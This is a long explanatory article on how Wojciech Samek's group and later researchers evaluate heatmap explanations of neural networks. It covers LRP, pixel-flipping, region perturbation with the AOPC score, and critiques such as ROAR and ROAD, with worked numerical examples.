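# Wojciech Samek's work on evaluating explanations of neural networks, from pixel-flipping to Quantus

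## Heatmaps and the missing correct answer

The computer scientist Wojciech Samek is a professor at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) and heads the artificial intelligence department of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI). He received his doctorate in machine learning from TU Berlin in 2014. He is also a fellow of BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, according to its profile page *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek*.

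A neural network that classifies images takes in a picture's pixel values and outputs a score for each category it covers, such as "horse" or "ship". It computes these scores through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to the next layer. Anyone can read the weights, but reading them does not explain why a particular photograph got a high score for "horse".

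Explanation methods, also called attribution methods, are meant to answer that question for one image at a time. They assign each pixel a number for its importance to the score, and these numbers are displayed as a picture called a heatmap. In *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a 2025 statement by his institute, Fraunhofer HHI, Samek describes heatmaps as showing which parts of an input contributed to a prediction and to what extent. The restriction to one prediction matters because the important parts can differ from image to image. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, a 2019 paper by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues with Samek as a corresponding author, shows ship photographs in which the wheelhouse counts most for one image and the sails or the bow for another. Averaging the heatmaps over all the ships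 yields little more than a blob in the middle of the frame.

### Three ways to compute a heatmap

By the mid-2010s researchers had several explanation methods that gave visibly different heatmaps for the same prediction. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015; journal version 2017) compared three of them. All three work backwards through the network from the output to the pixels. Below, f(x) is the score the network gives to an image x, and hₚ is the heatmap's value at pixel p.

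Sensitivity maps use partial derivatives. A partial derivative measures how fast the score would change if one pixel value changed by a tiny amount and the rest of the image stayed as it was. A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, hence three derivatives, and the method takes their joint size:

hₚ = ‖(∂f/∂r, ∂f/∂g, ∂f/∂b)‖

Taking the size of the derivative discards its sign, so the map does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use a car detector to explain a deeper problem. Sensitivity analysis shows what would make the image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car in the first place. For example, suppose the score is 2x₁ + 5x₂, and the input has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0. The score is 6 and all of it comes from x₁, but the derivatives are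 2 and 5, so a sensitivity map ranks x₂ higher. In deep networks the derivatives are also noisy. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, ran a network on successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient changed much more quickly from frame to frame than the score for "barbell" did.

Zeiler and Fergus designed deconvolution for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors (filters) across the image. The method sends a signal from the output back through the same filters in reverse. Where a pooling layer kept only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, deconvolution puts the signal back at the position of that response. At each rectifying layer, it sets negative values to zero. The result is a pattern in the image that goes with the output, but the zeroing deletes any evidence against the class.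 The method also doesn't keep the total of the signal fixed, so no formula connects the heatmap's values to f(x). Apart from the output itself, only the pooling positions carry information about the particular image into the calculation. Samek and colleagues showed that, as a result, the heatmap did not follow a handwritten digit when it was slightly rotated in a network without pooling layers.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is the method of Samek's own circle. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, with Samek as last author, built it on a conservation rule. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to f(x). Every neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, and the amounts passed down must add up to the amount it held. The total therefore stays the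 same in every layer, and at the bottom the relevances of the pixels sum to the score:

Σₚ hₚ = f(x)

Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current into a junction equals the current out.

Conservation fixes the total and says nothing about the shares. In the simplest version of LRP the shares follow the contributions that the lower neurons made when the network computed its score. The contribution zᵢⱼ of neuron i to neuron j is the activation of i times the weight on the connection, and neuron i gets back

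Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / (sum of all contributions to j)

Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and received contributions of 3 and 1. It passes back 3/4 = 0.75 to the first source and 1/4 = 0.25 to the second. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the relevance it gets back from them. Contributions can also be negative. If they are 3 and −1, the sum is 2 and the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, which still total 1. The negative share marks evidence against the class.

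The shares become excessively large when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so their shares are 30 and −29. Bach and colleagues therefore offer variants, including one that slightly enlarges the denominator but loses some relevance, and another that treats positive and negative contributions separately. The constant "bias" terms in most neurons also absorb some relevance, so in practice the pixel values often sum only approximately to f(x).

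A correct total doesn't make an explanation correct either. Bach and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Contributions of 3 and −1 give a score of 2, which this rule splits into 1.5 and 0.5. The parts still add up to the score, but an input that lowered the score now appears to have raised it. LRP is thus a family of procedures that satisfy a constraint, and some procedures that satisfy it give bad explanations. The theoretical argument for LRP over its two rivals comes from LRP's developers and concerns what each method is meant to compute. Experiments are needed to find out which heatmap best reflects what a given network did with a given image.

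### No answer key

A classifier is easy to evaluate when the test photographs have labels, because its accuracy is the share of images on which its output matches the label. Evaluating a heatmap the same way would require a record of which pixels the network relied on, and nobody has one. In their review, Samek and colleagues call it "generally impossible" to collect such ground truth explanations, because the expert who produced them would already have to understand how the network decides. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reach the same conclusion for language models, arguing that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it.

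Every weight and intermediate value in the network can be inspected, but a complete record of the arithmetic doesn't by itself show which pixels mattered. That requires a summary of the arithmetic, and there is no agreed definition of a correct one. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list the lack of such a definition among the field's open problems.

Researchers can know which inputs an explanation should highlight if they build the task themselves. Samek and Müller describe a toy task in which a network reads a sequence of numbers and has to add or subtract two of them, while the rest are random. If the network answers correctly, it must have used those two numbers, and a good explanation must assign the relevance to them. This method requires researchers to decide in advance which inputs carry the information. They can't do that for an ordinary photograph,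 where a horse, a saddle, a fence and a patch of grass may all help to predict the label.

Work on language models faces the same difficulty. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly, so they judge explanations by proxies, each with its own assumptions. Sun calls this "an open validation problem".

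### Faithfulness and plausibility

Without an answer key, the obvious test of a heatmap is whether it makes sense to people, which is probably not what one wants to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies. Human ratings and agreement with regions that annotators marked as important both measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

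Even a useful explanation may be unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighted text did not affect the model's output.

Samek and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a handwritten "3" and three candidate heatmaps. The first is random noise. The second is a mask that covers the whole digit. It doesn't explain why the image is a 3 and not an 8, because an 8 can contain all the same strokes, but it looks sensible because it shows where the 3 is. The third, a relevance heatmap, highlights the horizontal bar in the middle and the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes to close its loops. The absence of those strokes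 is evidence that the digit is a 3, and a mask of the digit can't show it.

Under LRP's simplest rule, a contribution is an activation times a weight, so blank pixels can receive relevance only if their value isn't zero. In one set of digit experiments, Bach and colleagues therefore coded white as −1 and black as 1, so that both could receive relevance. Whether a gap counts as evidence for or against a class also depends on the class. When Samek and colleagues used LRP to explain the score for "9" on an image of a 3, the gap at the upper left counted against a 9, which has a closed loop there, and the gap at the lower left counted in favour.

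We find the relevance heatmap of the 3 convincing largely because it matches the way a person would tell a 3 from an 8, and the figure's caption describes this agreement with human intuition as a strength. The agreement again shows only that the heatmap is plausible, and we cannot tell from the picture alone whether the network uses the gap.

Samek and colleagues write that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view" and need not match human intuition or fall on the object. The classifier may base its decision on context, or on statistics of the whole image that have no particular location. The heatmap also depends on how good the classifier is. A random classifier will produce random heatmaps, and a network that never saw a 3 in training cannot have learned that the gaps on the left matter. Samek and colleagues have found that heatmaps become more intuitive as accuracy rises, but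 this is not guaranteed. A heatmap that looks senseless could therefore come from a poor explanation method or from a poor classifier that the method has explained well, and looking at it more closely will not show which.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a case in a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that is not a neural network and uses statistics of small local image features. It recognised horses with excellent accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. But its LRP heatmap for a horse picture highlighted the lower left corner and largely left out the animal. The corner contained a source tag, a line of text with the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images had these tags, but the collection's organisers and users had not noticed them. Such models are called "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse of around 1900 that seemed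 to do sums but was responding to the questioner's reactions.

A person judging that heatmap by eye would rate it poorly. It would also score badly on the "pointing game", a common automatic test that checks whether the hottest point of a heatmap lies on the object. Samek and Müller object to such scores because they rate the explanation of a Clever Hans model as poor even though it correctly shows the model's strategy. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a neural network on the same collection, and its heatmap centred on the horse and rider, which a person judging by eye would prefer. Both heatmaps may well have been faithful to the models they explained.

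People inspecting heatmaps by eye can also miss a fault. The same neural network had its own shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. It used the padding that fills out a photograph to a square, which is mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues had gone through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this, and found it only when they clustered the heatmaps by computer.

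The heatmap did not settle the matter in either case. When the team cut the source tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's decision weakened considerably, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Changing the padding strongly affected the neural network's output for aeroplanes. These checks tested particular suspicions that a person had to form first, whereas Samek's group had already proposed a general test of heatmaps by removal.

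## Pixel-flipping and the 2017 comparison of heatmap methods

The first version of that test appeared in the 2015 paper on LRP. Bach and colleagues reasoned that if a heatmap ranks pixels correctly, changing the top-ranked pixels should quickly damage the prediction, while changing pixels it scores near zero should hardly matter. They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network that reached 99.2% accuracy.

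MNIST suited pixel-flipping because nearly every pixel is either black or white. With black coded as 1 and white as −1, Samek and his colleagues could "flip" a pixel by multiplying its value by −1, which swaps black and white. Pixels in photographs have no such obvious opposite. They note that a grey patch may hide a flower, but it will not hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

They took the threes and fours of the test set, about a thousand of each, and first flipped only blank pixels to which LRP had given high relevance. The score for the correct digit fell fast, and the threes turned into eights. This is evidence that the network used the gap on the left of the 3, which the heatmap could not show by itself. The evidence is not entirely clear-cut, because flipping a blank pixel also adds ink, so filling the gap both removes evidence for a 3 and draws part of an 8.

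The score also dropped sharply when they flipped the highest-ranked pixels first, whether they were ink or paper. It fell only slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. The average over all ten digits showed the same difference.

Bach and colleagues admitted that using digits gives "a mild bias towards our method", because a network can learn digits well and what it learns probably resembles what people look for. This is less certain for photographs. The experiment compared the method with picking pixels at random, but not with any other explanation method. They called the method a "starting point".

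### Region perturbation and the AOPC

In the same year Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs, in the preprint that became the 2017 journal article. They replaced single pixels with small square regions, and flipping with any operation that destroys what a region contains. The procedure, which they call region perturbation, runs as follows for one image:

1. Compute a heatmap for the class that the network predicts, and use it to rank the regions from most to least relevant.
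2. Record the network's score for that class on the intact image, f(x⁽⁰⁾).
3. Destroy the content of the top-ranked region and record the new score, f(x⁽¹⁾).
4. Leave that region destroyed, destroy the next one on the list, record the score again, and continue until L regions are gone.

The ranking stays fixed throughout, since nobody recomputes the heatmap on the damaged image. Repeating the procedure on many images gives the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

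AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L, averaged over all images

Each bracket is the fall in score after k regions have been destroyed, so the AOPC is the average fall. On a graph of the score against the number of destroyed regions, the AOPC corresponds to the area between the starting level and the curve below it. A larger value is better because it means the score fell early.

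Suppose two heatmaps rank the same four regions of an image differently. As the regions are removed in the first heatmap's order, the scores are 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The drops from the starting score are 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, which add up to 2.50, and dividing by 5 gives an AOPC of 0.50. In the second heatmap's order, the scores are 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.10, the drops add up to 1.45, and the AOPC is 0.29. Both sequences end at 0.10 because all four regions are gone by then, so the difference in AOPC comes entirely from the order. The first heatmap scores higher because it ranked the most important region first.

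### The experiment on photographs

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections. SUN397 and MIT Places contain scenes, such as abbeys and volcanoes, while ILSVRC2012, part of the ImageNet collection, mostly shows objects. The team used two existing networks of the same design without changing them. A network trained on about 2.4 million MIT Places images classified both sets of scenes, and one trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images classified the objects.

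Each region measured 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image, and Samek and colleagues destroyed the top 100, or 15.7% of the image. They chose this region size because it let them alter a significant part of the image in 100 steps and roughly matched the filters in the networks. They filled each region with uniform noise, in which every colour value is equally likely, so that a region would count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They ran the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

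Replacing 15.7% of a photograph with noise will usually lower the classifier's score, whichever regions are replaced. The team therefore also replaced regions in random order and plotted each method's AOPC relative to this baseline.

LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. The gaps between the methods and the random order were much wider on ILSVRC2012 than on the two sets of scenes. Samek and colleagues attribute this to clutter, because a busy scene contains evidence for its category almost everywhere, so choosing regions by heatmap has less advantage over choosing them at random. They repeated the evaluation with the networks in training mode, in which some neurons switch off at random, and LRP again came first.

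Sensitivity maps did worse than the random order on SUN397, but with the same network they clearly beat it on MIT Places, at least over the first steps. Samek and his coauthors attribute the difference to the training data: the network had learned from MIT Places images, and the SUN397 photographs lay outside the range of what it had seen. Partial derivatives reflect only small variations of the score around an image, and these may mean little where training never shaped the score. LRP and deconvolution depend less on such local behaviour.

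This would explain a ranking no better than chance, and another of their examples suggests how a ranking could be worse than chance. In a picture of a scooter, sensitivity analysis can give high values to the empty street, because adding scooter-like shapes there would raise the score. But covering the street with noise removes little evidence for a scooter. The explanation for SUN397 is still a conjecture, because the two collections may differ in other ways and the team ran no experiment to isolate the effect of unfamiliar images.

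LRP's first place is more secure than deconvolution's second, which depended on the size of the regions destroyed. In the appendix to the journal version, Samek and colleagues repeated the test with regions 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels wide. The stabilised form of LRP, which enlarges the denominator, led at every size. Deconvolution beat sensitivity analysis only at 9 and 19 pixels. They suggest that deconvolution heatmaps largely display the patterns of the network's filters, which were up to 11 pixels wide. Destroying a region about as large as a filter wipes out the filter's response, whereas destroying a single pixel barely changes it.

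### File sizes and a link with accuracy

Samek and colleagues added a second criterion, complexity. They believe a good heatmap should highlight only the relevant regions. Images with little random detail compress well, so they saved the heatmaps as image files and compared their sizes. In the 2015 preprint, the average JPEG heatmap for ILSVRC2012 was 22 KB for sensitivity analysis, 18 KB for deconvolution and 13 KB for LRP. The order was the same for the other two image collections and for PNG files.

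File size is only weak support for the main result, because a heatmap with one bright dot in a random place would compress better than any of the three and explain nothing. The measure also assumes that the network's evidence is sparse, although Samek and his coauthors observe that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. They treat complexity as an auxiliary criterion.

A last experiment used the heatmaps to judge the network. The team trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that its accuracy and its AOPC were correlated across successive stages of training. Samek and colleagues suggest that well-trained networks pick out the relevant structures in an image, while poorly trained ones rely on overall image statistics. If so, the AOPC might indicate how good a network is without labelled test images. They present this as first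 evidence and leave a thorough study to later work.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives another possible reason for the correlation by showing that the score depends on the network as well as on the explanation. For example, if a model adds up four inputs contributing 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, removing them in that order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0. The average is 0.75, in a version of the formula that omits the zero at the start. In a second model, the contributions are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average is 0.90. Both rankings are correct, but the second model gets the higher score because it relies on fewer inputs.

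The effect is large in real networks too. On one set of short texts, Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal for several language models. The best achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. The same problem arises when comparing a network partway through training with the finished one, because they are effectively different models. The AOPC on CIFAR-10 may have risen because the network came to rely on fewer pixels or gave higher scores to the unaltered images, even if the heatmaps were equally faithful throughout. This objection applies less to the comparison of LRP with other methods, because all the methods explained the same network on the same images.

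### LRP's developers as its examiners

The comparison had five authors, all of whom had also co-written the LRP paper. They had therefore devised both the test and the method that performed best on it. Sebastian Bach, the LRP paper's first author, is listed in the journal version of the comparison as Sebastian Lapuschkin.

They answer that LRP "does not artificially benefit" from the test. Region perturbation relies only on the assumption that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, which is independent of LRP's conservation rule. For example, if every value in an LRP heatmap is multiplied by ten, the values no longer sum to f(x), but the ranking and the AOPC stay the same.

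They also say LRP was at a disadvantage because they had designed it for networks that answer yes or no, where a score of zero means maximal uncertainty. The networks in the study chose among many classes and needed only to give the right class the highest score, so zero had no such meaning. The team could have retrained these networks, which came from other researchers, but preferred to use them unchanged. They also kept LRP's settings from the earlier paper without tuning them.

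Besides conserving the score, LRP differs from the other methods in giving negative values to evidence against the class, which puts that evidence at the bottom of the ranking. The sensitivity and deconvolution heatmaps in the study were unsigned, so a region that lowered the score could rank near the top, and destroying it could make the score rise. Because the test measures how far the score falls, it favours signed rankings. That advantage may well be deserved, since telling evidence for a class from evidence against it is part of explaining the score. Samek and colleagues attribute LRP's lead partly to this distinction, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the propagation rule.

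LRP's performance also depended on its settings. Among the stabilised variants, adding 100 to the denominator worked much better than adding 0.01, and in the appendix an intermediate value of 1 worked better still. The result for "LRP" therefore covers procedures of rather different quality.

Samek and his co-authors concede that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem". A gradient describes how the score responds to tiny, carefully directed changes in the pixels, whereas region perturbation replaces whole patches with arbitrary noise. A sensitivity map can describe the effect of tiny changes exactly and still come last. Its low AOPC shows only that it is a poor guide to the regions the score depends on, though people were using such maps to find those regions.

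### What a ranking leaves out

Region perturbation uses a heatmap only to rank regions. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about two closely related measures, deletion and insertion, which depend only on the relative order of the heatmap's values. Deletion tracks the score as the top-ranked pixels are removed, and insertion tracks it as they are added back to a blank image.

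Much of what a heatmap shows therefore goes untested. Suppose one heatmap gives the top three regions values of 10, 9 and 8, so that they look almost equally important, and another gives them 10, 1 and 0.1, so that one region looks decisive. Both get the same AOPC because they rank the regions in the same order. For the same reason, the test can't check LRP's central claim that each value is a share of the score.

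The test also barely checks negative values. An image holds about 640 regions of the size used in the study, and the team destroyed only the first 100. LRP ranks regions with strong evidence against the class last, so the test would normally never reach them. Samek and colleagues focused on the top of the ranking because they considered the order of the irrelevant regions unimportant, but the regions at the end of a signed ranking are the most negative, not the least relevant. Bach and colleagues had tested negative values directly on images of digits. They computed the heatmap of a 3 for the class "8" and flipped the most negative pixels, and partway through, the network classified the digit as an 8.

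Interactions between regions cause a different difficulty, which Edin and colleagues illustrate with two small models. In the first, part of the output requires two inputs together, so removing either one eliminates that part, and removing the other then changes nothing. In the second, either input is enough, so the output falls only when both are gone. The two inputs play identical roles in each model, yet the entire fall occurs at a single step. The highest evaluation score that any removal order can achieve is 0.925 for the first model and 0.6 for the second.

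Photographs may well contain both patterns. If a picture shows two horses and either is enough for the label "horse", destroying one may hardly change the score. A heatmap that correctly marks both animals would then get a modest AOPC. The problem comes from reducing a joint effect to a list, so improving the heatmap cannot fix it.

### The test in 2026

Researchers still use the procedure, often on data very different from the photographs for which Samek's group designed it. *DocXEval* (2026) applies the original formula to models that interpret documents from more than one kind of input. *Interventional Analysis of Evidence Faithfulness in Generative Cloud Removal* (2026) adapts it to networks that reconstruct the ground beneath clouds in satellite images. In that study, the experimenters replace the top-ranked 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the evidence with material from another scene, average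 the loss in image quality, and compare it with the loss from random replacements.

*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) uses the AOPC to check LRP on networks that analyse EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It also tests a single heatmap aggregated over many recordings, using the same order of removal for the entire test set. On average, this heatmap did about as well as a simpler gradient method that computed a new heatmap for every recording, though its results varied more. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes the AOPC in a formal account of faithfulness, as a test of whether an explanation's ordering agrees with how the model behaves when the input is changed accordingly.

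Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce heatmaps that score well on the deletion and insertion tests. During training, they rank regions instead of single pixels and vary the grid, partly to keep the network from finding pixel-level shortcuts to a good score. The risk of such shortcuts is one reason a high score is weaker evidence that heatmaps are faithful when the method was trained on the same test.

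In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) tested their own method with more safeguards than the 2017 study had. They used 1,000 photographs to choose the settings for MambaLIFT and for a version of LRP adapted to the same type of image classifier, then ran the final test on another 1,000. They removed pixels most relevant first and then least relevant first, and measured the gap between the two curves, as Samek and colleagues had proposed in their preprint. When they replaced pixels with the mean colour, the gap on the smaller of two networks was 0.01 for a random ranking, 3.88 for the LRP variant and 4.16 for MambaLIFT. When they blurred the pixels instead, MambaLIFT no longer met their standard for superiority over LRP on either network.

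## What altering the image or the model can show

MambaLIFT lost its clear lead when Kakati and Puhan changed only the replacement for the removed pixels. A removal test always has to put something in place of those pixels, and the network responds to the replacement as well as to the missing pixels.

### Lost evidence or a strange picture

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the score can fall either because the altered pixels held evidence for the class or because the altered image looks strange to the network. A network's scores are dependable only for inputs like those in its training data, and a photograph full of grey or noisy patches is not like them. Its score may therefore fall even though plenty of evidence for the class remains. Pixel-flipping measures only the fall, so it cannot separate the two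 causes.

They measured how serious this is with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. They then trained a new network of the same design on pictures damaged in this way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels evidently held most of what a network needs to name the object, so the original network probably lost much of its accuracy because the damaged pictures were unlike those it was trained on. The comparison isn't exact, because the new network may have learned to use evidence that the old one ignored.

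The strangeness of altered images can even reverse a comparison between explanations. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, applied pixel-flipping to Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad areas of an image. The score fell faster when they masked pixels at random than when they followed the Grad-CAM heatmap, which by the test's standard made the random ranking the better explanation. This is probably because random masking scatters dots across the whole image, while following the heatmap removes a compact area and leaves the rest intact.

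The 2017 comparison reported each method's AOPC relative to random removal, which takes out the average effect of the noise but does not correct for the pattern of the removed regions. If the test removes scattered regions for one heatmap and the same number in a clump for another, one altered image may look stranger than the other. Samek has since accepted the general point in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020), which lists images outside the training distribution as a potential problem with the test.

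### The choice of replacement value

Even when the altered example isn't unusual, the replacement value can determine which input counts as more important. Suppose a model computes the score f = x₁ + 3x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Replacing x₁ with zero lowers the score by 2, and replacing x₂ with zero lowers it by 3, so x₂ matters more. Now suppose we replace each input with its average over the dataset, which is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Replacing x₁ still lowers the score by 2, but replacing x₂ changes nothing because it already has its average value, so x₁ matters more.

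Both answers are valid, since the first compares each input with zero and the second with a typical case. But the choice between them determines which explanations pass the test. A sensitivity map for this model always gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 3, so its order is right only if the experimenter uses zeros rather than means. The same difficulty arises in photographs, where the grey patch hides a flower but not a koala's fur.

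Some explanation methods have this choice built in. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference image x̃, often a black one, and moves in a straight line to the real image x, averaging the derivatives along the way:

hᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x̃ and x)

In the example, a reference of zeros gives values of 2 and 3, and a reference of means gives 2 and 0, the same as the falls in the removal test. Kakati and Puhan found that in a deep network, contrary to what the example suggests, Integrated Gradients did worse when its reference matched the test's replacement value. With mean-colour replacement on the smaller network, the gap between the two removal orders was 0.42 when Integrated Gradients also used the mean colour as its reference, and 2.54 when it used an average over four noise images. The average may have done better because it smooths the noisy derivatives.

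### Inpainting

If the problem is that the altered images are strange, the obvious remedy is to fill the gaps less conspicuously. For their review, Samek and colleagues repeated pixel-flipping with inpainting, which fills each gap to match its surroundings. They tested three explanation methods on two common image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The methods were LRP, Integrated Gradients and occlusion analysis, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

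All three methods did much better than a random ranking. With Integrated Gradients, the network's score fell by far the fastest at first, but then levelled off. Removing the 10% of pixels it ranked highest from a picture of a Greater Swiss mountain dog eliminated most of the network's score for the breed, although the picture looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues conclude that the method had in effect built an adversarial example, an image with small changes that mislead a network but not a person. With LRP and occlusion, the score kept falling until the evidence for the class was gone.

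So inpainting removes the visible patches but doesn't guarantee that the network treats the picture as an ordinary one. The result also depends on where the experimenter stops, since a short test would favour Integrated Gradients and a longer one may not. Samek and colleagues interpret the levelling off as a failure of Integrated Gradients to find the whole pattern that the network relied on. That is reasonable if an explanation is meant to cover all the evidence, but the pixels that Integrated Gradients picked did control the score. Occlusion had an advantage because it computes its heatmap by a procedure much like the test.

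### Retraining on the damaged pictures

Hooker and colleagues devised a different test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a heatmap for every training and test image and replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images for each setting. Because these networks have seen similar alterations during training, a loss of accuracy should mean a loss of information.

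They tested the idea on an artificial task with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, and ranked the inputs in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly while they were still removing useless inputs. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the inputs and reached the informative ones.

On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, three basic methods (sensitivity maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) did no better than choosing pixels at random. Guided Backpropagation computes derivatives backwards through the network but discards negative signals at each rectifying layer. Two methods that combine heatmaps from 15 noisy copies of an image did far better. The comparison did not include LRP.

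Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the heatmaps. This matters most when a picture contains several cues for the same class. In the horse photographs with source tags, for example, if the heatmaps correctly marked the tag, the experimenter would erase it from every picture, and a new classifier would learn to recognise the horses instead. Its accuracy might hardly drop, in which case the correct heatmaps would score badly. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy should fall sharply once all the redundant cues are gone, which is why they test several levels of removal. But the level at which it falls still depends on what the new classifier can learn, even though the heatmaps were meant to explain the original one.

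Retraining also lets a network learn from the shape of the removed area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so greying out the marked area covers the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. A retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the grey area, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

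They express the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let x′ be the altered image, C its class and M the mask, that is, the outline of the removed pixels. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side sets bounds on the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the surviving pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The next term is the information about the class in the mask alone. The last is the information about the class that the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If the removed pixels are filled with a flat grey, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the information in the mask.

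The leak was large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, and with masks from one explanation method it classified CIFAR-10 images with almost 80% accuracy. A network trained on the full images reached 85%.

Their own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the mask by estimating each removed pixel from its neighbours. The four direct neighbours count for 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones for 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise. With this filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of the explanation methods. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between the results with and without retraining, it was 0.84 when they removed the most relevant pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least relevant first. Filling with a fixed colour gave 0.15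 and 0.09. With ROAD they could therefore skip retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are still biased towards blurry heatmaps. This would make sense for ROAD, because a single missing pixel is easy to estimate from its neighbours, while a solid block is not. Removing the broad areas marked by a blurry heatmap would then destroy more information than removing fine detail, even if the network relied on the fine detail.

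### Most relevant first, or least relevant first

Removing the most relevant pixels first should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order as removing the least relevant first. Rong and colleagues found almost no agreement when they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour. The rank correlation between the two tests was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. A smoothed version of Integrated Gradients ranked last among four variants in one test and first in the other. Filling in the removed pixels with ROAD's method raised the correlations to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without.

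Rong and colleagues point out that complete agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be good at finding irrelevant pixels and worse at ordering the relevant ones. But with a correlation of zero, an author could choose the winning method by choosing the removal order.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, also attribute contradictory rankings to the freedom in choosing a replacement. They say the two competing orders make the problem worse, and they combine both in one measure. Kakati and Puhan's figures show why the gap between the curves is more informative than either curve alone. On the smaller network, a random ranking gave areas under the two curves of 5.47 and 5.48, so the damage unrelated to the ranking cancelled out. For the LRP variant, the areas were 3.50 and 7.37.

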